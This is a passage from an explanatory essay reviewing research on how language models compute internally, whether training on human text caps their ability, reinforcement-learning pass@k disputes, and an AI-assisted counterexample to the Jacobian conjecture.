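Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in several open models, including Llama 3 8B. A small share of a model's neurons, its simplest computing units, did most of the computation, and each important neuron followed a narrow rule. For example, a neuron might respond when the result lies in a certain range and raise the scores of all answers in that range. No single rule gives the answer, but many of them raise the score of the correct number.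 Disabling the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy more on sums that fit that rule than on others. The researchers call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a general algorithm and with memorization of whole sums.

Both sides can use these findings. The rules concern quantities, such as the size of a result or its last digit, rather than associations between words. But narrow rules cover only some cases, while the schoolbook method works for numbers of any length, so how well a model adds two-digit numbers is weak evidence of how well it adds longer ones.

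### Counting characters to place a line break

Some text files break every line at a fixed width. To predict the next token in such a file, a model has to recognize when the next word won't fit on the line. This is hard for a language model because it receives tokens rather than individual characters.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model usually predicted the breaks correctly at every width. They found that the model represents four quantities that are not written in the text: the length of each token, the number of characters so far in the line, the line width and the number of characters left in the line.

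In one example, the line has 42 characters so far, the limit is about 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs 10 characters including its space and full stop. The model estimates the remaining space, about 8 characters, by comparing the current count with the width of earlier lines. It then compares that space with the length of the word it is about to write. The word won't fit, so the model predicts a line break.

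The model makes this comparison geometrically. Character counts lie along a curve, with 42 close to 43 and farther from 60, and line widths lie along a similar curve. Parts of the model called attention heads rotate one curve against the other until each count lines up with a slightly larger width. A strong match indicates that the end of the line is near. One head cannot distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can do so together.

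Gurnee and colleagues edited the model's internal count without editing the text, and this changed whether the model predicted a line break. Deleting the part of the activations that held the count harmed predictions of line breaks much more than predictions of other tokens.

The model learned to count characters without anyone setting out to teach it. Files with fixed line widths are common in training text, and a model that counts has a lower loss on them, so in this case the training objective favored a procedure more elaborate than word association. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated part of the work on open models and found that they vary in how well they place line breaks, and that size alone does not determine this.

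### Concepts a model is ready to name

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic, including researchers from the rhyming and line-break studies, looked for a more general division of labor inside Claude. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures an activation's average effect on the model's later output across many contexts. This identifies concepts the model is "poised to verbalize", even if it never writes them down.

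The researchers call these representations the J-space. They report that a model can hold an intermediate result there while it silently works out an answer, and that different procedures can use the same content. For example, once "France" is in the J-space, the model can use it to name the country's capital, currency or continent. When they blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally and recalled simple facts, but lost the abilities they describe as higher-order.

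If this is right, the same model would both reason and associate, so asking which one it does is too simple. Fluent grammar and familiar facts would come mostly from automatic processing, while tasks with several hidden steps would depend on a smaller set of representations. Bender's account would fit the grammar and familiar facts better than the tasks with hidden steps.

The name comes from a theory of human consciousness in which the brain makes a small amount of information widely available through a "global workspace". Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, discuss the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They corresponded with one of the Anthropic researchers during the study, which changed partly in response to their questions, so their commentary is informed but is not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space*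 reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work doesn't show whether Claude has experiences. The evidence about silent reasoning doesn't depend on that question.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model's internal representations can also be much worse than its answers suggest. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on taxi routes in New York City, each given as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. By three measures, the trained models had learned the map. They almost always proposed legal turns and usually reached the destination, and a probe could read the current intersection from their activations with more than 90 per cent accuracy.

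The researchers then applied a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations from there. A model trained on shortest routes did so only about a tenth of the time. The map the researchers reconstructed from its directions contained streets that don't exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

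The flaw did not show on the usual routes, where the model's success rate was nearly 100 per cent. When the researchers forced it to take a different turn about 1 per cent of the time, the rate fell to about two thirds. The internal flaw therefore corresponded to a practical weakness, which the ordinary test missed because it included no forced turns.

A model trained on random walks through the city did much better on most of these measures and handled many more detours. The researchers found the same contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games represented the board coherently but one trained on championship games did not. Random games and random walks cover many situations that good players and sensible drivers avoid. Since all of these models had the same training objective, the variety of their training data is a better explanation for the difference than the objective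 is.

### Orbits without gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked a similar question about physics. They trained a model on simulated planetary orbits to find out whether it would get from predictions like Kepler's to a law like Newton's. Kepler could predict the planets' positions without knowing what force moved them. Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², gives the force between two bodies from their masses and distance apart, and it also applies to tides and falling objects.

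The model predicted the orbits very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet, which should be easy for a system that already represents gravitation, but its force predictions were poor. A program that searches for a simple formula to fit data did not recover Newton's law from these predictions, and it found different formulas for different samples of solar systems. The model had apparently learned to continue orbits without learning one general law.

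This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee knowledge of the underlying cause. It is weaker evidence that the model contained nothing like gravitation, because brief training on a new task might not reveal a law stored in an unexpected form. The first Othello probes missed the distinction between "mine" and "theirs" for a similar reason. The researchers also found that Othello models given new tasks tended to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves, which a model doesn't need to tell apart to predict the next move.

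In practice, the result means that someone can use the model to predict orbits like those in its training data, but shouldn't trust it to give the forces just because its orbits are right.

### A familiar name and an invented paper

If researchers understand how a model works, they might be able to predict its mistakes. Lindsey and colleagues did this for one kind of hallucination (the invention of false information).

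Training to predict the next word can lead a base model to invent an answer. Without its chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", since a sentence like that usually continues with a sport and the name is unknown. In the chat format, after post-training, the same model responds that it has no record of such a person. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "can't answer" are active by default in that format, and that features for known names and known answers switch them off. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, the "known" features suppress the refusal and the model answers.

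The researchers then asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the 200-line language model mentioned earlier. It named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. Some of the "known" features were active, apparently because the model recognized his name. They weakened the refusal even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they activated the features for the question about Michael Batkin, the model named a sport at random.

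The mechanism suggests that invented facts will turn up in answers about people whose names are common in the training text but whose particular works or dates are rare. "It only predicts the next word" gives no reason to expect more invented facts about Karpathy than about an unknown researcher. However, the evidence comes from a few prompts, and in one intervention, activating the features for unknown names failed to make the model refuse to answer about Michael Jordan.

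Gurnee and colleagues made a more surprising forecast in the line-break study. They noticed that some of the attention heads that count characters also respond to "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that record changes to computer code. They guessed that "@@" in ordinary prose would disrupt the count, and it did. They then inserted 180 different two-character strings into one passage. Most had only a moderate effect on the predicted line break, and the few that disrupted it badly were mostly symbols used in code. This weakness would be hard to guess from a description of the training objective.

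### Detecting wrong answers from the inside

Tracing a mechanism takes a lot of work for each behavior. It takes less work to train a detector on many right and wrong answers so that it learns which internal signs distinguish them. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, built one called Gnosis, which uses a model's final-layer activations and attention patterns to estimate the probability that its answer is correct. They trained it on about 14,000 mathematics problems and 40,000 trivia questions, using known answers as labels.

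They measured its accuracy mainly by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. These are the results for their smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Trivia | Academic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the model's token probabilities | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
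| Probe on the last answer token | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Separate 8-billion-parameter judging model | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Gnosis | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Across the four models in the main comparison, Gnosis scored between 0.85 and 0.96 at judging mathematics answers. It came close to its best accuracy after seeing only 40 per cent of an answer, so a program could use it to stop a failing attempt early. Gnosis did not always beat large external judges, although the abstract says it did so consistently. For the largest model tested, gpt-oss-20B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the mathematics answers better than Gnosis (0.92 against 0.85) just by reading them. Gemini also did slightly better on academic questions, while Gnosis did better on trivia.

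The results are evidence that a model's activations contain information about whether it is going wrong, even when the text sounds confident. They don't show what that information is, and it may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Gnosis transferred best between related models that write in a similar style, and Ghasemabadi and Niu do not claim that it can judge every model.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a detector flags 90 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 450 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so 90 per cent of its flags are correct. If only 20 are wrong, it flags 18 wrong answers and 98 right ones, so most of its flags are mistaken.

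### Signals in the token probabilities

Customers of commercial models usually cannot see activations, but some companies provide the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) used these probabilities to look for signs of failure in written reasoning. Their signals included how widely the probability was spread across tokens and the gap in probability between the top two.

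They describe two patterns. In a "committed" failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the early tokens predict the failure better than the whole text does. In "persistent uncertainty", signs of trouble accumulate to the end. They classed 14 of 23 combinations of model and test as committed and nine as persistent, and report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. That figure overstates the support for their predictions, because they called a case committed when an early part of the text predicted failure better than the whole, so all 14 committed cases were bound to fit. The average advantage of the early part was also small, 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1.

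Their comparison with a simple baseline, how often repeated answers agree, is more useful. They had three models answer each of 198 hard science questions 15 times. On PR-AUC, a measure of how well a method picks out failures, agreement scored about 0.78 and the token signals from a single answer about 0.42. Random guessing would score the same as the failure rate. Adding the token signals to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but with so few failures, each gain could be due to chance.

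Checking whether repeated answers agree takes 15 times as much computing, and it misses cases where a model gives the same wrong answer every time. Even so, someone with access only to token probabilities would do better to ask the question repeatedly than to rely on how uncertain one answer looks.

### Which behaviors researchers have examined

Most of this evidence comes from behaviors that researchers chose because they expected to find something. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. They call these examples existence proofs, meaning that the examples show a mechanism operating in at least some cases. Even in those cases, their explanations cover only a small part of the computation. Their approximate copy of the model also reuses the original's attention patterns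 without explaining them, although much of the computation in some tasks happens in attention.

The models are mostly small or old by late-2026 standards. The Othello, taxi and orbit models each learned a single narrow kind of data. Claude 3.5 Haiku was a lightweight product two years ago, and Ghasemabadi and Niu tested models of up to 20 billion parameters. Larger models may represent more and rely less on narrow rules. The multilingual results suggest this, since Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features between languages than a smaller model did. But the studies of maps and orbits give reason not to assume it for any particular subject. Keller and Eisenmann judge that such research is still far from explaining all the behaviors and capabilities of language models.

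The tasks are also short. A trace of the kind Lindsey and colleagues use explains one output token, such as "Austin" or "rabbit". When Claude Code repaired Piper's game, it would have written many hundreds of tokens, read files and responded to the results of its commands. None of these studies traces a model through a job like that.

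## Whether human text sets a limit on what a model can learn

Some people accept that language models compute more than word associations, but still expect a model trained on human writing to be no more capable than the writers. Pretraining rewards matching what people wrote, so it seems to offer no reward for abilities those people lacked. Whether that follows depends on what abilities a model needs to predict human writing well.

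### What the loss consists of

Researchers call the average loss in pretraining the cross-entropy. It is the sum of two quantities:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

Here p is the true distribution of the next token in a given context, and q is the distribution the model computes. H(p) is the entropy of the text, the average loss that even a perfect predictor would have. D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the gap between the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise.

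The entropy is about 0.56 nats for the earlier question with a popular wrong answer. A model that splits its probability evenly has a gap of 0.13 nats, and one that puts 99 per cent on the right answer has a gap of about 2.9. Training cannot lower the entropy of the text, so it can reduce the loss only by narrowing the gap.

In *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of advanced AI, use a medical report to explain what closing the gap involves. A patient has become confused and developed tremors, and the report continues, "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The doctor only had to write down the laboratory result, but the model has to guess it. In their example, the model gives "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent and "normal" 20 per cent. The next word is "normal", so the loss is 1.61 nats, compared with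 0.36 if it had been "elevated", and training shifts the weights slightly towards whatever favored "normal".

"Elevated" and "normal" both fit the sentence grammatically, but medical knowledge helps to predict which comes next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are the only options and that half of the patients have liver disease. Ammonia is elevated in 95 per cent of those patients and 45 per cent of the others. A model that ignores liver disease does best by giving "elevated" a probability of 70 per cent for every patient, which results in an average loss of 0.61. A model that uses an earlier mention of liver disease can reduce the loss to 0.44.

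To close the gap completely, a model would have to predict as well as the context allows. That would require modeling whatever produced the text, including the patient's illness, though not necessarily as a doctor does. The model trained on planetary orbits, for example, predicted them very accurately, apparently without learning Newton's law.

### Predicting and imitating

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the line "8,051, 83, 97" by choosing 83 and 97 and multiplying them, but a model predicting the line sees 8,051 first and has to factor it. The example shows that predicting a text can require more ability than its writer had, though Yudkowsky doesn't expect a language model to factor the products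 of large primes.

The same applies to the results section of a scientific paper, where researchers describe an experiment they have already run. It also applies to human mistakes, because predicting which mistake a particular person will make requires more information about that person's thinking than the person has. Yudkowsky compares a model that can do this to an actress who accurately plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

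This is a good answer to the claim that training a model to match human text can never reward more than human ability. But Yudkowsky also wrote that the training task is harder than "being an actual human", and several readers objected. One pointed out that human brains also predict what their senses will register, and that doing this perfectly would be about as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. In the comments, Yudkowsky agreed that a general comparison of the two tasks would be false. He said he was only answering people who think a model cannot become smarter than the text it imitates.

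### Why a reward is not a guarantee

The reader who made the comparison with human brains also objected that knowing what would lower a system's loss reveals very little about what the system will do. A real model has a limited number of weights, limited computation per token and limited training text. Factoring large numbers would lower the loss, for example, but language models still can't do it.

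Some abilities also barely lower the training loss. An ability that lowers the loss by 2 nats on one token in ten million lowers the average loss by 0.0000002 nats. Learning to use commas correctly would lower it far more. Training may therefore never produce the rarely useful ability, even in a model large enough to have it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of this. They write that a very small model might only learn to produce medical-sounding gibberish, and that nobody knows whether language models will be able to automate scientific progress. Their argument removes one reason to expect a limit at human level, but it doesn't show how capable a given model will become.

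A reader who works in biology defended the word "imitator" as a practical guide. Someone who thinks of a model as an imitator of internet text would guess that it will probably get an unusual variant of an algorithm wrong. McCoy and colleagues' cipher tests support that guess for older models. So a description that is wrong about the limits of training can still help predict errors.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun doubts that a model that predicts text well will also write long texts well. As one reader summarized his argument, each token a model generates takes the text a little further from the human writing the model learned to predict. In the reader's example, ChatGPT writes that a chess queen has been captured when it hasn't, and then continues as if it had. If each token had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a fatal error, only 0.7 per cent of 5,000-token texts would avoid one.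 But this calculation assumes that mistakes are never corrected, and an agent that runs its code and reads the error message may be able to fix its mistakes.

### How a model can outplay its teachers

Even a perfect predictor would not necessarily perform better than people. If it generates text by sampling from its predictions, it makes human mistakes as often as humans do. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified case in which several experts each supply an equal share of the training examples and the model learns their mixture exactly. The model's expected score is then the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert.

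Lowering the temperature can make a model more accurate than the average person it learned from. In a hypothetical chess position, 40 per cent of players find the best move and the rest are divided equally among six different blunders, at 10 per cent each. A model that learned from these players and samples at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature near zero it plays the best move almost always, because it picks the move that the largest share of players chose.

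Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small models on games from the chess site Lichess, written as lists of moves. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. None of them received the rules or a view of the board. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, the chess models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 each reached a rating of about 1500. They were rated higher than their training players only at low temperatures. For the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. Its estimated chance of winning rose by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Zhang and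 colleagues conclude that the model gained most of its advantage by avoiding blunders at a few important moments.

The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its training games were not varied enough. They found that, in common positions, players chose from a narrower range of moves in the datasets with higher rating limits. If stronger players tend to make the same mistakes, a vote among them doesn't remove those mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison of only three datasets.

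### When a vote helps

If three advisers are each right 60 per cent of the time, independently of one another, their majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. This is the sum of the probability that all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) and the probability that exactly two are right (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). With 25 such advisers, the majority is right about 85 per cent of the time.

The improvement disappears if the advisers share their errors. If all three rely on the same book, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, as often as each adviser alone. If they err independently but each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right even less often, 35.2 per cent of the time. Lowering the temperature likewise makes the popular wrong answer more likely, raising its probability from 75 to 90 per cent at a temperature of 0.5.

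A model can also benefit from experts who know different things. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert is reliable on one kind of input and guesses on the others, a model trained on all of them can beat every one of them at low temperature. The random guesses are spread across many answers, while the knowledgeable expert's answers concentrate on the correct one. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect skill selection and distinguish it from skill denoising and skill generalization. In experiments with simulated experts, they found that several kinds of diversity in the data help a model surpass its sources.

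The chess result refutes the claim that a model trained to predict human behavior can't outperform the humans in its training data, but it doesn't show that such a model can find something no human could. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the model's rating of 1500 is well below the ratings of strong human players.

### Many attempts at the same problem

Yudkowsky and Soares cite AlphaGo Zero, a program Google DeepMind released in 2017 that learned the board game Go without human examples. It played only against itself and surpassed the best human players after three days. But it was not a language model, and Go has exact rules and a clear winner. Developers who use reinforcement learning on a language model similarly reward answers that pass a check, but they usually start from a model that has learned from human text. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities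 or only makes existing ones more reliable.

They usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 indicates whether the model can solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts.

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Its average pass@1 is 11 per cent, and its average pass@256 is over 99 per cent. After reinforcement learning, it solves A in 90 per cent of attempts but never solves B. Its average pass@1 has risen to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 has fallen to 50 per cent.

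*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to their base models on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training made models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach, but did not give them new ones.

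A model given many attempts may reach a correct numerical answer by luck. To check for this, researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems the models had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

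Even if Yue and colleagues are right that reinforcement learning adds little to what a base model can reach, human text may not be the limit. A base model that succeeds once in 200 attempts may have found a solution that nobody has written down. How useful that solution is in practice depends on whether someone can pick it out from the 199 failures, which is easy when a program can check the answers but hard otherwise.

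They also found that distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend what the smaller model could solve at every number of attempts. Distillation usually trains the smaller model to predict the stronger model's tokens, so next-token prediction can teach a model new solutions if the training text, which need not come from people, contains them.

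### Problems that no attempt had solved

In reinforcement learning, a model usually learns nothing from a problem it fails on every attempt, as in the experiments with physical formulas. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, found a way around this using puzzles based on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game about sorting robots. They invented both the puzzles and the programming language for solving them, so the solutions could not have been in the training text.

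Sun and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which solved none of the test problems in one family of puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed. So they first gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which brought the rate of complete solutions above zero but below 1 per cent. Then they switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100 per cent.

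This is hard to describe as making an existing solution more likely. The family has 100 test problems, so the starting model failed about 12,800 times in a row, and its average success rate was probably below 1 in 4,000. But the example is narrow, and its success depended on partial credit, which many tasks don't offer. In a separate test with simulations of bouncing balls, models trained this way could handle harder versions and some new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem required a different kind of approach.

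Other results on combining skills conflict. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on problems that each needed one of two mathematical skills, and the models almost always failed on problems that needed both. But Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on a number puzzle could solve longer puzzles and ones whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure. These models did worse with some structures than with others, so the answer may depend on which skills a problem combines and how.

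### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree, but several now explain the falling pass@k scores without concluding that models learn nothing new. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed individual problems through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which bases rewards on checked answers. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. But the trained model no longer solved a larger number that the base model had sometimes solved, so the total number of solved problems fell.

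They blame training that continues on problems the model can already solve. If one attempt in eight succeeds, pass@256 is already almost 100 per cent, so more practice can barely raise it but can make the model's attempts less varied. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. Their method penalizes failed attempts even when all eight fail, so training on these problems still changed the model.

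But the gains were small. With the full version of the method, pass@256 rose by 0.4 points on one test and 0.2 on another, and did not change on a third. It rose by 10 points on the AIME 2025 competition, but that has only 30 problems, so the model solved three more.

In a more controlled experiment, *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) found that reinforcement learning gave models no strategies they hadn't already seen. The researchers taught a small model to do arithmetic with relabeled numbers by two methods, working forward from the start or backward from the result. Each method suited one of two types of problem. One model had learned both methods but chose between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught it to match the method to the problem, and it then got at least 95 per cent right on harder problems. Models that had learned only one method leveled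 off at about 50 or 60 per cent. The training also made each method more accurate.

Help from a stronger model can take a model beyond its starting abilities. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) added a small number of the stronger model's worked solutions in each of three rounds of training, choosing problems at the edge of what the model being trained could solve. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The gain is not evidence that reinforcement learning alone can produce such an improvement.

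*What Broke & Why* (2026) found the familiar crossover, in which training improves accuracy on one attempt but lowers it on 64. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model given standard training could no longer solve 6.3 per cent of the problems the base model could solve, while it newly solved 5.4 per cent. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the problems most likely to be lost are those the base model rarely solves. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, found a small improvement on both measures but also concluded that the model mostly used what it already knew. They note that it could solve 94.5 per cent of the problems within 256 attempts before training, and that probes found no change in how well it represented reasoning mistakes.

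| Study | Model and problems | One attempt, before and after | Many attempts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, invented puzzles | 0%, nearly 100% | 0%, 100% (128 attempts) |
| Chen and colleagues, standard training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, competition mathematics | 64.5%, 77.5% | 96.2%, 93.0% (256 attempts) |
| *What Broke & Why* | Qwen3-14B | Up 2.1 points | 66.7%, 63.3% (64 attempts) |
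| Bangera and Gupta | OLMo-2-1B, school mathematics | 58.0%, 61.3% | 94.5%, 96.9% (256 attempts) |

The distinction between gaining new abilities and using old ones more reliably may also be less clear than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a chain of reasoning shrinks with every step. If a solution takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 60 per cent of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90 per cent per step, it succeeds about once in eight. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem it would almost certainly have failed to solve in 256 attempts.

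These training experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, mostly on mathematics and short programs. Companies rarely release the base models behind their leading products, so outsiders can't make the same comparison for those systems.

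## What working code, mathematical discoveries and actions establish

The training experiments mostly used problems whose answers the researchers already knew. In 2026, companies and users reported that language models had settled open questions in mathematics, rewritten a large program and broken into another company's systems. Anyone can judge these reports without deciding what "predicts the next word" means, because a proof, a program or a break-in leaves evidence to examine.

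A verified success proves that a system did something once, under the conditions of that attempt. Showing that it does so reliably requires counting the failures as well. Whether it will change an industry also depends on price, demand and how much of the work is left for people to do.

### Checking a proof without knowing its author

About a hundred years ago, the mathematician David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement must either be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, some A and "A implies the new statement". The definition sets no condition on who or what wrote the list. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, adds that mathematicians don't submit proofs in this form, so other mathematicians read an informal argument and decide whether they believe it.

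A proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle, is a program that checks every step of a proof once someone has translated it into the program's formal language. The translation used to be very slow. According to The Indian Express, a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in 11 days. Claude didn't discover that proof, but a language model can help with the checking because Lean applies the same rules to each step, whoever wrote it.

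A proof assistant will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. A person therefore still has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims, as Idrissi (2026) points out in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*. Idrissi also recommends continuing to audit systems that have been right before, since an update or a new subject can change how well they do.

### A counterexample anyone can compute

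The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, concerns polynomial maps. These take a list of numbers and return another list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian matrix contains the rate at which each output changes with each input. The determinant of that matrix measures how the map scales small volumes near a point, and if it isn't zero, the map has an inverse near that point. Keller asked whether a map whose determinant is the same nonzero constant at every point must have a polynomial inverse everywhere.

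With one variable, the answer is yes. The determinant is then just the derivative, and a polynomial with constant derivative c has the form cx + d, which (y − d)/c reverses. With three variables, the answer turned out to be no. On July 19, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a map that he had found using Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reproduces the post. The map's three outputs are:

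- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must have a constant, nonzero determinant and give the same output for two different inputs. When x = 0, the rows of the matrix are (3yz + 7y³, 8y, 1), (3z + 12y², 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0). Expanding along the last row gives a determinant of 2 × (8y × 0 − 1 × 1) = −2 for all y and z. For other values of x the algebra is longer, but every term that contains a variable cancels, leaving −2.

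Now take the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). The first gives (−1/4, 0, 0), since every term except z vanishes. For the second, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The outputs are then:

- −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The two inputs both give the output (−1/4, 0, 0), so no inverse can exist, because it would have to return two different answers for that output. The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) also gives that output.

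This kind of result is the clearest evidence in a dispute about ability. Keller's question covered infinitely many maps, but a single counterexample answers it, and this one is short enough to fit in a social media post. A reader who distrusts Anthropic, Alpöge and language models in general can still check the calculation.

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also checked the determinant and the shared output in Isabelle. They used AI to help write the formal proof, but that doesn't weaken it. They extended the counterexample to every dimension from three up by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. In *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, Gao (2026) constructed more examples, including one in five dimensions where a typical output comes from twelve inputs.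 The two-dimensional conjecture remains open.

### Luck, recall and the human share

Recall is an unlikely explanation, because mathematicians had looked for a counterexample for decades without publishing one. A lucky find by blind search is also very unlikely. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, points out that the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 nonconstant coefficients, all of which must be zero. A polynomial of the same degree as the map has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and three such polynomials have 360 (*Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, 2026).

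A person can sometimes find a result that is hard to find by blind search. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, derived essentially the same map by hand. He had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wanted to know how someone could have found the map without AI. He chose x + x²y + x³z as one of the three outputs. This factors into x(1 + xy + x²z), and no output of an invertible polynomial map can factor like that. Any map that has this output and a constant nonzero Jacobian determinant is therefore a counterexample.

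Van den Essen then assumed that the other two outputs were linear in z and made the simplest choice at each step. His last unknown had to satisfy 9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0, which gives λ = −2/3, and the resulting map is Alpöge's with its coordinates rescaled. He needed only elementary algebra, though nobody had found this route in the previous 87 years. But he already knew that a counterexample existed, and a former student had pointed him to the output that factors.

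Claude's share of the work is less certain. In his post, Alpöge credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with raising the question and Fable with "working during the world cup final". Van den Essen writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, apart from his use of Claude. The evidence therefore better supports the claim that an expert using Fable disproved the conjecture than the claim that Fable did it alone.

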